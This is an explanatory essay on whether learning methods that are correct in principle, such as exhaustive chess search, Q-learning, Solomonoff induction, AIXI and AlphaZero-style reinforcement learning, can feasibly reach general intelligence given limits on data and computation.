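# Whether learning methods that are correct in principle can feasibly reach general intelligence

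## What it means for a learning method to be correct in principle

A learning method is a procedure by which a machine gets better at a task through experience, without a programmer writing out the rules. It is correct in principle if it would reach its goal given unlimited experience, computation and time. It is feasible if it reaches the goal within stated limits on data, computation, money and time. There is a serious case that several methods are correct in principle as routes to general intelligence, which most often means the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals in different settings. The best known is reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Researchers disagree about whether any of these methods is also feasible, partly because "it works" can mean several different things.

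### A correct method that nobody can carry out

Perfect play in chess is possible in principle but far from feasible. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes the method. The machine generates every legal move from the current position, then every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game. The rules guarantee that each game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. The machine works backward from these results to label every earlier position. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, and drawn otherwise. The machine then plays a move that leads to the best position for itself.

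There are too many lines to check. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 10³ possibilities, and a typical game lasts about 40 such pairs, which gives about 10¹²⁰ lines from the opening position. Shannon estimated that a machine checking one line per microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. The calculation actually gives a much larger figure, since 10¹²⁰ microseconds is about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years.

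Faster hardware hardly helps with this. The leading machine on the November list of TOP500 (2026), which ranks the world's supercomputers, is LineShine in Shenzhen, with a measured speed of about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. If LineShine could process a whole game in a single operation, it would still need about 10⁹⁴ years. A better algorithm helps far more. Many lines of play pass through the same positions, and Shannon estimated that there are roughly 10⁴³ distinct positions. If LineShine processed each position only once, again in a single operation, it would finish in about 10¹⁷ years, which is still some ten million times the age of the universe.

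Shannon dropped the demand for perfect chess, proposed a rough score for positions (a queen counts 9, a rook 5, and so on) and had the machine look only a few moves ahead. Much later AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned Go and then chess by trial and error. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) reports that its only reward in Go was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of the game. AlphaZero became stronger than human experts, although chess remains unsolved. So a proof that one correct method is infeasible is little evidence about whether a slightly easier goal can be reached, and general intelligence does not have to be perfect.

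### Five claims

When someone says that a method can produce intelligent behaviour, they may be making any of these claims:

1. The machine can represent the right behaviour: some setting of its memory would produce it.
2. The method finds that behaviour in the limit, with unlimited experience and computation.
3. The method finds it from a realistic amount of experience.
4. The method finds it with a realistic amount of computation.
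5. The method does all this within a budget that someone will pay.

A method for which the first two claims hold is correct in principle. Feasibility takes all five.

Being able to represent a solution is of little use without a way to find it. Shannon also imagined a "dictionary" that lists the correct move for each of the 10⁴³ chess positions. It would contain perfect play, but no one can fill it in. Full search does find perfect play in the limit, and it needs no experience because the programmer supplies the rules. Its only failing is that it requires too much computation. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learner that could cope with any computable environment, is even less feasible computationally, because no computer can run it exactly, however long it has.

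The budget should be listed separately because it depends on what people want as well as on what machines can do. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* reports a November 2026 count by Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI. By that count, the largest known AI data centres hold the equivalent of 15.8 million H100s, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, and the two biggest sites account for about 2.1 million of them. A training run that would bankrupt a university can be an ordinary expense for the owners of such a site, but even they have to expect a result worth the price.

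### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. Silver and colleagues count even a robot's own body as part of the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward, a single number that measures progress toward a goal. In one of their examples, a kitchen robot's reward measures cleanliness. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions in each situation, and learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward. A rollout (called an episode in older papers) is one complete attempt at a task, from the first step to the reward.

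Q-learning is among the simplest methods of this kind. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q, for each pair of a situation and an action. The entry is an estimate of all the reward still to come if the agent takes that action and plays well afterwards. After every step the agent adjusts the entry it has just used:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward received + best Q in the next situation)

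Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Because the formula includes the best Q of the next situation, a reward at the end of a task comes to affect the estimates for the actions that led to it, one step further back at a time. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q but sometimes picks one at random so that it keeps discovering things. If the agent keeps trying every action in every situation and α follows a suitable schedule, the table converges to the correct values with probability 1. Q-learning is therefore correct in principle for any task small enough to fit in its table.

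### A lock that defeats it

Whether a method converges is a separate question from how long it takes, as a combination lock can show. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) includes a small test in which an agent has eight attempts to open a lock whose code has three different digits. There are 720 possible codes, so each random guess has just under a 0.14% chance of success, and an agent that only guesses has about a 1% chance of opening the lock.

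Suppose the lock is longer, so that each attempt consists of fifty presses, each on one of two buttons. The agent receives a reward of 1 for the full code and 0 for anything else. It can represent the right behaviour, which is just a list of fifty presses. Q-learning with occasional random actions will also find the code in the limit, because random presses will eventually produce it. But as Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018) point out in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, if the table starts at zero in a lock of this type, every entry stays at zero until the first full success, so the agent learns nothing from its failures. Each attempt until then is a guess with a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of success, or about one in 10¹⁵. At one attempt per second, the first success would take some 36 million years on average. The agent cannot get enough experience, even though each attempt takes very little computation.

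A different way of exploring removes the problem, at least if the agent can see when it has gone off track. Jin and colleagues start every entry of the table at its highest possible value and add a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries an action more often. This leads the agent to try untested actions and lower their values if the results are worse than estimated. It therefore works through the possibilities systematically instead of waiting for fifty lucky presses in a row. They prove that the experience the agent needs for a given accuracy grows at most as the fifth power of the number of steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the length of the lock multiplies that bound by about 32, whereas it increases the number of attempts the random guesser needs from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰.

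The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains the saving in another way. The number of complete policies grows exponentially, but an agent doesn't have to treat each one as a separate candidate. It can instead try to cover every combination of step, situation and action, and the number of combinations is only the product of the three counts. The fifty-press lock has two situations ("on track" and "off track") and two actions, so there are 50 × 2 × 2 = 200 combinations.

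Whether a learning method is feasible depends on the task as well as the method. If a lock gives no sign of a mistake until the whole code has been entered, no method can do better than trying the codes one after another, so some tasks are hard for every learner that starts from nothing. Other tasks are manageable even for crude methods. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) identifies structures that limit how much experience Q-learning needs when it explores purely at random. Silver and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee on how much experience reinforcement learning needs, and they grant that one can construct environments in which it fails. But they conjecture that it will succeed in the complex environments that matter in practice.

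### Pretraining, and the units of cost

Today's large AI models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than on a table. Developers set most of these parameters by pretraining. The network reads an enormous collection of text or other data and predicts each next piece, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the parameters to make the actual next pieces more probable. Reinforcement learning then starts from the resulting base model rather than from nothing. It often uses mathematics and code, where a program can check whether an answer is right and give the reward automatically.

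The lock example shows why pretraining comes first. Suppose that pretraining has taught a model enough about locks to choose the right button 90% of the time. It will then enter all fifty presses correctly about once in 194 attempts, instead of once in 10¹⁵, so reinforcement learning has successes to build on early in training. But the model got this head start from a large amount of text recording other people's experience, and researchers disagree about how to count that experience.

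Sample efficiency describes how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A learner with poor sample efficiency can still be affordable. If attempts take place inside a computer, more computation provides more experience, and a million attempts at a dollar each cost a million dollars. If each attempt means growing a crop or running a company for a year, the limit is time, and extra chips help little.

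The unit for computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the size of a training run is the total number of operations it uses. Supercomputer rankings use a similar word, "exaflop", for a speed. Scientific American's *China’s LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings with more than two quintillion calculations* explains that an exaflop is a quintillion (10¹⁸) operations per second. At its measured speed, the LineShine supercomputer would take about 17 months to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

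Scaling laws connect this cost with results. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to a series of training runs of different sizes, in order to predict how a larger one will perform. A common form is

error = floor + a × C^(−b)

where C is the amount of computation, the floor is the error that no amount of computation removes, and a and b come from the fit. The exponent b matters most. If b is 0.1, then halving the part of the error above the floor takes 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as much computation, and halving it again takes another factor of a thousand. Such a law can be very regular and still describe a method that soon becomes unaffordable. It is also a summary of past runs and not a theorem, and the error it predicts may be only loosely related to the abilities that people care about.

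### What counts as general intelligence

Silver and colleagues define general intelligence by what a system can do, describing intelligence as a flexible ability to achieve goals. The AI researcher François Chollet instead defines it by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

Whether a method has reached general intelligence can depend on whether we define intelligence by what a system can do or by how efficiently it learns. Imagine a system that does nearly every kind of office work well, but needed millions of attempts to learn each kind and would need millions more to learn a new one. By the first definition, it is close to general intelligence, and an owner with enough resources may accept the amount of experience it needs. By the second, it has made very little progress, and more training would add skills without making it more intelligent. Two people could therefore agree on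 every measurement of the system and still disagree about whether the method that built it has succeeded.

### Four positions on feasibility

Silver and colleagues expect that agents learning by trial and error to maximise reward in a sufficiently rich environment will develop general intelligence in practice. Others think the current method, pretraining followed by very large-scale reinforcement learning, will get there within budgets that companies can raise. A third group holds that present methods need too much experience to learn each new skill, and that a more efficient way of learning must be found first. The most pessimistic position is that learning human-like intelligence from data is computationally intractable, meaning that the computation required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic machine could complete it.

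## What the theory of learning guarantees, and at what cost

In theory, the most general learning methods are those that consider every computer program that could explain what the learner has seen. Researchers have proved strong theorems about these methods, but the best methods cannot run on any computer, and the versions that can run need far more computation than anyone will ever have. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs much less computation, but its guarantees cover only small problems.

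### Predicting with every program

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published a way to predict any sequence of data, on the assumption that some computer program generates it. The method, known as Solomonoff induction, has four steps:

1. List every program that a computer could run.
2. Discard each program whose output does not begin with the data seen so far.
3. Give each remaining program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight.
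4. Predict each possible next symbol in proportion to the total weight of the programs that output it next.

Suppose the data are 0101010101. A program that prints "01" forever might be 20 bits long, and one that prints "01" five times and then only 1s might be 35 bits long. Both fit the data, but the shorter one has 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, times the weight, so judging by these two programs alone, the next digit is almost certainly 0. If a 1 appears instead, the shorter program no longer fits the data, and the longer one gets all the weight.

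This method needs very little data. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) derives a bound on prediction errors for sequences without randomness. It implies that the method makes at most about 1.4 × K wrong predictions, however long the sequence goes on, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the sequence. In a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the method would therefore make fewer than 1,400 mistakes. Hutter concludes that sequence prediction has a universal solution if we ignore computation.

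### AIXI

A weather forecast does not change the weather, but an agent's actions change what it sees next. Hutter extended Solomonoff's method to agents and called the result AIXI. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write its rule for choosing an action in one line:

aₜ* = argmax(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, t is the present step, and m is the number of steps the agent looks ahead. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

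- Each q is a program that might be the agent's whole environment. Given a list of actions, it outputs the observations and rewards that follow. The last sum includes only programs that reproduce everything that has happened so far as well as the particular future under consideration.
- 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the program's weight, as in Solomonoff induction.
- The square brackets hold the total reward in that future.
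- Each Σ to the left of the brackets adds up the things the environment might return at one step, and each max picks the best action at a later step.
- The argmax picks the present action with the highest total.

Suppose only two programs still fit the agent's experience. Under the 10-bit program, pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 and pressing the right gives 0. Under the 12-bit program, left gives 0 and right gives 10. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the probabilities are 80% and 20%. The expected reward is 0.8 for left and 2 for right, so AIXI presses right. If no reward comes, the 12-bit program no longer fits, and AIXI presses left from then on.

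### In what sense AIXI is optimal

By construction, AIXI earns the highest possible reward averaged over all computable environments, with simple ones counting the most. This does not guarantee that it does well in the environment it is actually in. Hutter gives an example with two possible worlds and two possible first actions. In each world, one action leads to full reward forever and the other to none, but the good action in one world is the bad one in the other. An agent that starts out not knowing which world it is in cannot be sure of doing well, however clever it is.

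Hutter therefore proves the weaker result that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. He also reports a more useful result for restricted classes of environment. If some agent can reach the best long-run average reward in every environment in the class, then an agent of AIXI's type built for that class can too. This applies, for example, to a standard class of environments in which the agent can always recover from its mistakes.

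Later work took away much of this reassurance. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class contains all computable environments, so the property doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that acts at random. They also showed that AIXI's behaviour can depend heavily on the programming language used to measure program length. For prediction, changing the language adds only a constant number of mistakes, but there is no such result for AIXI.

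In their most striking example, they take any fixed policy, such as always pressing the left button, and construct a language that gives a very high weight to one particular world. This world behaves normally as long as the agent presses left, but gives no reward ever again after any other press. AIXI then keeps pressing left as long as it expects more reward from doing so than some small threshold. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.01, AIXI would keep pressing left for 0.02 per step even if the other button actually gave 1. It never discovers this, because everything it sees while pressing left fits both the normal world and the one where any other press ends all reward.

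Although no one would choose such a language on purpose, there is no agreed way to identify a natural one, and Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is optimal only relative to the choice of language. More exploration helps, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions one method, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a candidate environment at random, according to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were the real one. This should eventually lead the agent to try the other button. However, this kind of exploration can be fatal in a world with real traps.

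### What the computable versions cost

AIXI cannot run on a computer because its choices depend on what every program outputs. Some programs run forever without producing anything more, and no general procedure can identify all of them. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that even unlimited time would not be enough. When a computer cannot compute an answer directly, it can sometimes reach it by revising a guess until the guess stops changing. Given a suitable definition of long-run reward, this method works for an agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best, although no one can tell when the guess has settled. The method fails for AIXI itself, partly because no procedure can always tell whether two actions are exactly tied.

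Hutter's remedy is AIXItl, which is restricted to programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per action. Each program is a complete agent that outputs an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow. Before it starts, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the programs that provably never overestimate their reward. To choose each action, it runs all the remaining programs and follows the one with the highest estimate. Hutter proves that, measured by these estimates, AIXItl is at least as good as any program within the limits that has such a proof.

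Each action takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. Suppose t is a million steps and the LineShine supercomputer works on nothing else, with each operation counting as one step.

| Longest program | Number of programs | Time for one action |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits (about 12 characters of text) | about 10³⁰ | about 18 billion years |
| 1,000 bits (about 125 characters) | about 10³⁰¹ | about 10²⁸¹ years |

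A computer a thousand times faster would allow programs only 10 bits longer. AIXItl must also search for proofs, which takes on the order of L² × 2^L steps, where L is the length of the longest proof. A proof about a program is normally much longer than the program. Even if 1,000 bits were enough for a proof, AIXItl would need about 10³⁰⁷ steps before its first action.

Hutter acknowledged this and deliberately separated the amount of data a learner needs from the amount of computation. His example is a message encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher whose security depends on how hard it is to split a large number into its prime factors. AIXI needs hardly any data to learn to read such messages, because a short program can describe the decryption. But that program is extremely slow, because it has to find the factors.

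A related result sounds much more practical. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a single algorithm that solves any precisely specified problem almost as fast as the best program for it. It spends 10% of its time searching for proofs that some program solves the problem within a certain time, 10% working out those time limits for the case at hand, and 80% running the most promising program found so far. Its total running time is at most

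5 × T + d × (time needed to calculate T) + c

where T is the proven time limit of the best program. The constants d and c depend on that program but not on the size of the problem. If there is an undiscovered way to multiply large matrices much faster, for example, and a proof that it works, this algorithm will match it to within a factor of about five on large enough matrices, without anyone having to discover it first.

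The "large enough" condition is hard to meet because the constant c is about 40 × 2^(L+1) × L², where L is now the length of the proof. For a 1,000-bit proof, c is about 10³⁰⁹ steps, and the formula leaves out a further constant factor. Hutter calls the constants tremendous and presents his result partly as a warning against ignoring such terms. The algorithm also needs a formal specification of the problem, which nobody has for driving a car well or running a company.

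### A version that ran on a workstation

Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI that could run on an ordinary workstation. It simplifies AIXI in two major ways. First, it considers only prediction suffix trees rather than all programs, and gives smaller trees more weight. These trees predict the next bit of experience from the most recent ones (at most 96 bits in the tests). Second, it samples a few hundred or a few thousand possible futures before each move rather than examining all of them.

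They tested the agent on a set of small games without telling it the rules, though they adjusted settings such as how far it looked ahead. In one game, Tiger, the agent chooses between a door that hides a tiger and a door that hides gold, and it can first listen for the tiger with 85% accuracy. The table shows how much experience the agent needed for near-optimal play in four of the games.

| Game | Steps of experience | Search time per step |
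|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Noughts and crosses against a random opponent | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Poker with a three-card deck | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

The hardest test was a version of Pacman in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. This is an impressive result for one general method, given that the game has about 10⁶⁰ possible states.

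The agent built by Veness and colleagues is still a long way from general intelligence. They say it would be unrealistic to expect it to cope with real images or sound, because the trees would have to be far too large. They also had to add random exploration by hand, since AIXI's own way of deciding when to explore required too much computation. They made the agent feasible by giving up most of the generality that made AIXI interesting.

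### What ordinary reinforcement learning guarantees

Q-learning needs very little computation per step, and Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that its table converges as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. Their proof also requires that the situation include everything relevant to what happens next, and that α, the size of the adjustments, shrink at the right speed. The successive values of α must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as they do if α is 1/n the nth time the agent tries an action in a given situation. The agent can then always correct early errors, and random noise eventually averages out.

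This guarantee has no deadline. A sample-complexity bound does, because it limits the amount of experience that a learner needs. For Q-learning with the exploration bonuses that Jin, Bubeck and colleagues studied, the number of steps needed is at most about

H⁵ × S × A / ε²

ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in one attempt, S is the number of situations, A is the number of actions, and ε is how far the agent's average total reward may fall short of the best possible.

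The combination lock shows how much such a bound matters. With 100 presses instead of 50, an agent that presses at random needs 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, attempts on average. At a billion attempts per second, that would take about 40 trillion years.

Now suppose that the agent can see whether it is still on track and explores deliberately. At the first position where it does not know the correct button, it presses one it has not yet tried there. If the press is wrong, the agent sees this at once and uses the other button on its next attempt. Each position can cause at most one failed attempt, so the agent opens the lock within 101 attempts.

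The general bound is much looser than this. With H = 100, S = 2, A = 2 and ε = 0.5, it is about 1.6 × 10¹¹ presses, or 1.6 billion attempts, because the bound also has to hold for environments that respond at random. That is still roughly 10²⁰ times fewer attempts than guessing needs.

Hutter shows that any agent, even AIXI, may have to try nearly all the possibilities if the right answer follows no simple pattern. For a lock that takes 100 presses and gives no sign of progress, that is again about 10³⁰ attempts. But if a 20-bit program can print the code, a learner that tries codes in order of description length will find it within about two million attempts.

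Bounds like H⁵ × S × A / ε² are useful only when S, the number of situations, is small enough to list them all. In the Pacman game S is 10⁶⁰, which makes the bound too large to be useful. MC-AIXI-CTW still learned to play passably after seeing a tiny fraction of those situations, because its trees treat situations with similar recent histories as alike. This is an example of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some explanations or behaviours over others that fit its data equally well.

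### The no-free-lunch theorem

Every learner needs an inductive bias. Under David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, as summarised in *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), all learning algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely.

Suppose that mushrooms differ in three yes-or-no features, so there are eight kinds, and each kind is either poisonous or safe. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for which kinds are poisonous. A learner that has seen six kinds, and knows which of them are poisonous, can rule out all but four rules. For each unseen kind, two of the four make it poisonous and two make it safe. If all the rules are equally likely, any prediction about an unseen kind has a 50% chance of being right, so a learner that looks for patterns does no better than one that always bets against them.

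The theorem assumes that all problems are equally likely, so it does not prove that general intelligence is impossible. If all problems were equally likely, almost everything would be noise. Among all sequences of 1,000 bits, for example, fewer than one in 2⁹⁹ has a description of 900 bits or less. The data that people care about are full of regularities, and Brcic and Yampolskiy note that some learners beat others once problems have more structure. Solomonoff's weights rest on the assumption that data have this kind of structure.

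The theorem rules out a system that learns every conceivable task equally well. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues more broadly that a claim of general intelligence has no definite meaning until someone specifies the range of tasks and the available resources. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that general intelligence is out of reach. Majumdar points out that people are not general in an absolute sense either, since their abilities fit a particular environment and culture. A machine could match them across the tasks that people care about without contradicting the theorem. Hardness proofs aimed specifically at human-like intelligence are a separate argument.

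### How the fit between bias and world sets the cost

A theorem in the work of Veness and colleagues makes the value of a good bias precise, at least for prediction. Take a learner that spreads its initial belief over a set of possible environments. Its total squared prediction error, over all the steps so far, is at most

−ln(w) + D

for any environment in the set. Here w is the initial probability that the learner gave to that environment, and D measures how far the environment's predictions differ from the truth over the same steps. If the set contains the true environment, D is zero for it. With an initial probability of 2^(−1000), the limit on the total error is then about 693. With an initial probability of 2^(−20), it is about 14.

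A learner's bias can be too broad or too narrow. If the learner includes every possibility, each one gets a tiny probability, which slows learning and makes the computation infeasible. A learner that includes only a few simple possibilities needs little computation, but if none of them is close to the truth, D keeps growing and more data will not fix it. AIXI is an extreme case of the first problem, and MC-AIXI-CTW would run into the second if someone connected it to a camera.

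A good bias helps even more when an agent has to search for a reward. Hutter observes that a penalty of order 2^K need not apply once the agent has gathered information about its environment, because K then counts only what the agent still does not know. If an agent already knows 80 of the 100 presses that open a lock that gives no sign of progress, about a million codes remain, and a computer can try them all in a moment. But if the agent is certain of those 80 presses and one is wrong, it will never open the lock. Whether a learning method is feasible therefore depends on how well its inductive bias, including anything it has learned beforehand, fits its environment.

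## The view that reward and experience are enough

The most optimistic of the four positions is that an agent needs only a reward, a rich environment and a good method of learning by trial and error. On this view, planning, language, social skill and the other abilities associated with intelligence will appear because they help the agent collect more reward. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, made this case in *Reward is enough* with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup. Silver and Sutton have since founded companies to act on it, although their plans differ on where the experience should come from.

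### What a rich environment demands

Researchers have often given each ability its own training goal. A vision system learns to label photographs, for example, and a language model learns to predict text. Silver and colleagues argue that a single goal can produce all of these abilities. Their example is a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger. It must recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to hide them, remember the places, and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. Nobody has to reward memory or deception separately, because a squirrel without them eats less.

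"Reward is enough" also argues that the choice of reward hardly matters. Suppose an agent receives +1 each time it collects a round pebble. To collect as many as possible, it may need to tell round pebbles from others, find its way to beaches, understand how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, use vehicles, quarry stone for new pebbles, and eventually build a corporation. The goal is trivial, but the agent develops these abilities by dealing with a complicated world.

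Silver and colleagues apply the same reasoning to general intelligence, which other researchers often measure with a large set of separate tasks. They think one reward in one complex environment is enough, because a long life in such an environment already contains a huge variety of smaller goals. Even a robot whose only aim is to keep its battery charged might have to navigate, repair itself and get along with the people whose sockets it uses.

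Whether maximising reward leads to general intelligence depends largely on how rich the environment is. Winning at Go requires only the skills of Go, so an agent that maximises wins will never learn to speak. Silver and colleagues do not specify an environment that would be rich enough, but they expect many different ones to work, just as human brains develop sophisticated abilities under very different upbringings.

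### A hypothesis and a conjecture

Silver and colleagues make two claims, a hypothesis and a conjecture. The hypothesis is that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". This describes very successful behaviour but leaves open how to find it, and they allow that a good agent might depend on undiscovered algorithms. The conjecture is that powerful reinforcement learning agents will, in practice, become intelligent when they learn in complex environments.

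Only the conjecture is about feasibility, and the hypothesis could be true even if the conjecture is false. The best possible pebble collector may well run a corporation, but an agent that starts with random movements will find its first pebbles by wandering along a beach. If founding a corporation takes fifty correct decisions before it yields one extra pebble, the agent faces the same problem as with the fifty-press combination lock. Picking up pebbles by hand brings reward immediately, so the agent could easily spend its whole life doing that.

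The data scientist Herbert Roitblat has fairly objected that the hypothesis explains success only after the fact. If an agent shows some ability, one can nearly always name a reward that the ability serves. If it lacks the ability, one can reply that the environment did not demand it or that the agent was not really maximising reward. It is therefore hard to think of an observation that would count against the hypothesis. The conjecture is easier to test, since people can build such agents and see what they learn, but if an agent failed, one could always reply that it was not powerful enough.

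Silver and colleagues offer no "theoretical guarantee on the sample efficiency" of such agents, and they expect how quickly abilities emerge to depend on the environment, the algorithm and the agent's inductive biases. They can point to evolution, which they describe as a process that maximises reproductive success, as a case where trial and error produced intelligence. But that case gives little indication of how much experience and computation it would take to produce intelligence again.

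### How much a single number can convey

In their 2022 reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, Peter Vamplew and colleagues accept that intelligence may come from maximising reward but deny that the reward can be a single number. They argue that people and animals pursue several goals at once, and that agents should keep a separate score for each.

Suppose a pebble-collecting robot can behave in three ways. One earns 10 points for pebbles and 0 for safety, another earns 0 and 10, and a compromise earns 4 and 4. If the reward is a weighted average of the two scores, the robot will never choose the compromise, because the compromise always scores 4 and one of the extremes scores at least 5 whatever the weights.

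A different formula solves this problem. If the reward is the lower of the two totals, the compromise gets 4 and the extremes get 0. Silver and colleagues hold that a single number can also express weighted goals, attitudes to risk and a person's ongoing feedback. But the designer has to choose the formula in advance. If priorities change, an agent that has learned only the combined score may have to relearn a great deal, while an agent with separate scores can weigh them differently. Vamplew and colleagues also consider single-number rewards too dangerous for a very capable agent, because it may sacrifice anything that the number leaves out. These are good reasons to design agents differently, but they do not show that an agent with a single reward cannot become intelligent.

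A more serious worry for feasibility is that the reward carries too little information to learn from. Silver and colleagues reply that an agent can use much more than the reward itself:

- It can learn which situations tend to lead to reward. Once it has found that a certain beach yields about 30 pebbles, reaching the beach counts as progress, and later so does reaching the road to the beach.
- It can learn to predict what it will observe next. Every observation then teaches it something about the world, even when it gets no reward, and it can use these predictions to plan.
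- It can watch other agents. A robot that sees people carrying buckets to the beach does not have to invent the bucket.

In *Reward is enough*, the reward defines the agent's goal, and most of the agent's knowledge comes from everything else it observes. This makes the view more plausible and more modest than the title suggests. The agent still has to find enough reward to know which parts of that knowledge matter. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that learning from little experience in complex environments is difficult, and present this as a challenge for researchers.

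### AlphaZero

Their main example is AlphaZero, the program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from a reward at the end of each game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it works. A neural network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability for each possible move, and an estimate v of the final result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. The parameters start at random values, so at first both outputs are worthless. Training then repeats a cycle:

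1. Before each move, the program explores 800 continuations from the current position. It favours moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good positions, and that it has not yet tried much.
2. It chooses its move according to how often the search tried each option. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
3. The rules give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
4. The training program adjusts the network so that v moves closer to z and the move probabilities move closer to the proportions from the search.

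In symbols, the training program reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here p is the network's probability for a move, π is the share of the search that went to that move, and the sum runs over all the moves. Suppose the network gives a strong move a probability of 10%, but the search explores it in 400 of the 800 continuations. The network will then learn to give that move a probability closer to 50%. The next search starts with better suggestions and can find still better moves.

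The search largely solves the problem of the poor signal by providing a target for every move. A win, draw or loss carries at most 1.6 bits of information, so the results of all 44 million games that AlphaZero played while learning chess would fit in about 9 megabytes. But training used 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion positions, each with its own target. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, an interview with a roboticist who rebuilt AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, contrasts this with simple reinforcement learning on language models, where the training method has to identify which of perhaps 100,000 pieces of text led to the right answer.

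Silver, Hubert and colleagues used 5,000 first-generation TPUs (Google's own AI chips) to play the games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network. They trained a separate network for each game and tested it in a 100-game match.

| Game | Games played in training | Training time | Result of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
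| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60 wins and 40 losses against an earlier version, AlphaGo Zero |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that relied on many years of human expertise. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after less than two. It also discovered for itself the twelve chess openings people play most. This is strong evidence that an agent can reach and pass human knowledge in a field without seeing any of it.

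AlphaZero needed a lot of experience despite its short training times. In nine hours it played 44 million games of chess, about 1,360 per second, using 5,000 chips. The same training would take about five years on one chip. The method was fairly general, since the same algorithm worked for all three games with almost no changes. But each game needed its own network, so after learning chess, AlphaZero had to start shogi from random moves.

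### Why board games suit this method

Board games have at least three features that make this kind of training possible. The first is a perfect simulator. AlphaZero had the exact rules and used them both to play games and to look ahead. At 40 milliseconds per move, the published figures imply about 90 moves per game, counting both sides. With 800 continuations before each move, AlphaZero must have examined roughly 3 trillion while learning chess. Each one took little computation, and AlphaZero could undo it afterward.

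Small errors in a simulator can add up quickly. If a simulator predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, it gets a sequence of 100 steps entirely right only about 37% of the time, and a sequence of 500 steps less than 1% of the time. Some of the errors may be harmless, but an agent that searches for the highest reward is likely to find the ones that make the reward look higher than it is. A chess program doesn't have this problem, however deeply it searches, because the rules of chess let it simulate every move exactly.

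Self-play also gives the agent an opponent of its own strength. Even when both sides play badly, every game that does not end in a draw gives one side a win, whereas a beginner in the combination lock almost never succeeds and so learns nothing. The opponent improves as the agent does, so the games never become too easy to learn from.

Finally, the rules of a game determine who has won, without effort or dispute. No such rule determines whether a lesson went well or a company is in good shape, and feedback on these may take months.

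Outside games, learning can take far longer without a simulator. If a robot needed 44 million attempts at a household task and each took an hour, one robot would need about 5,000 years, and 5,000 robots running continuously would need a year. The robots also could not try 800 ways of carrying a glass before each movement and then undo them all. Silver and colleagues also mention successes with Atari video games and robotic grasping, but they accept that all their examples are far narrower than the environments that animals face.

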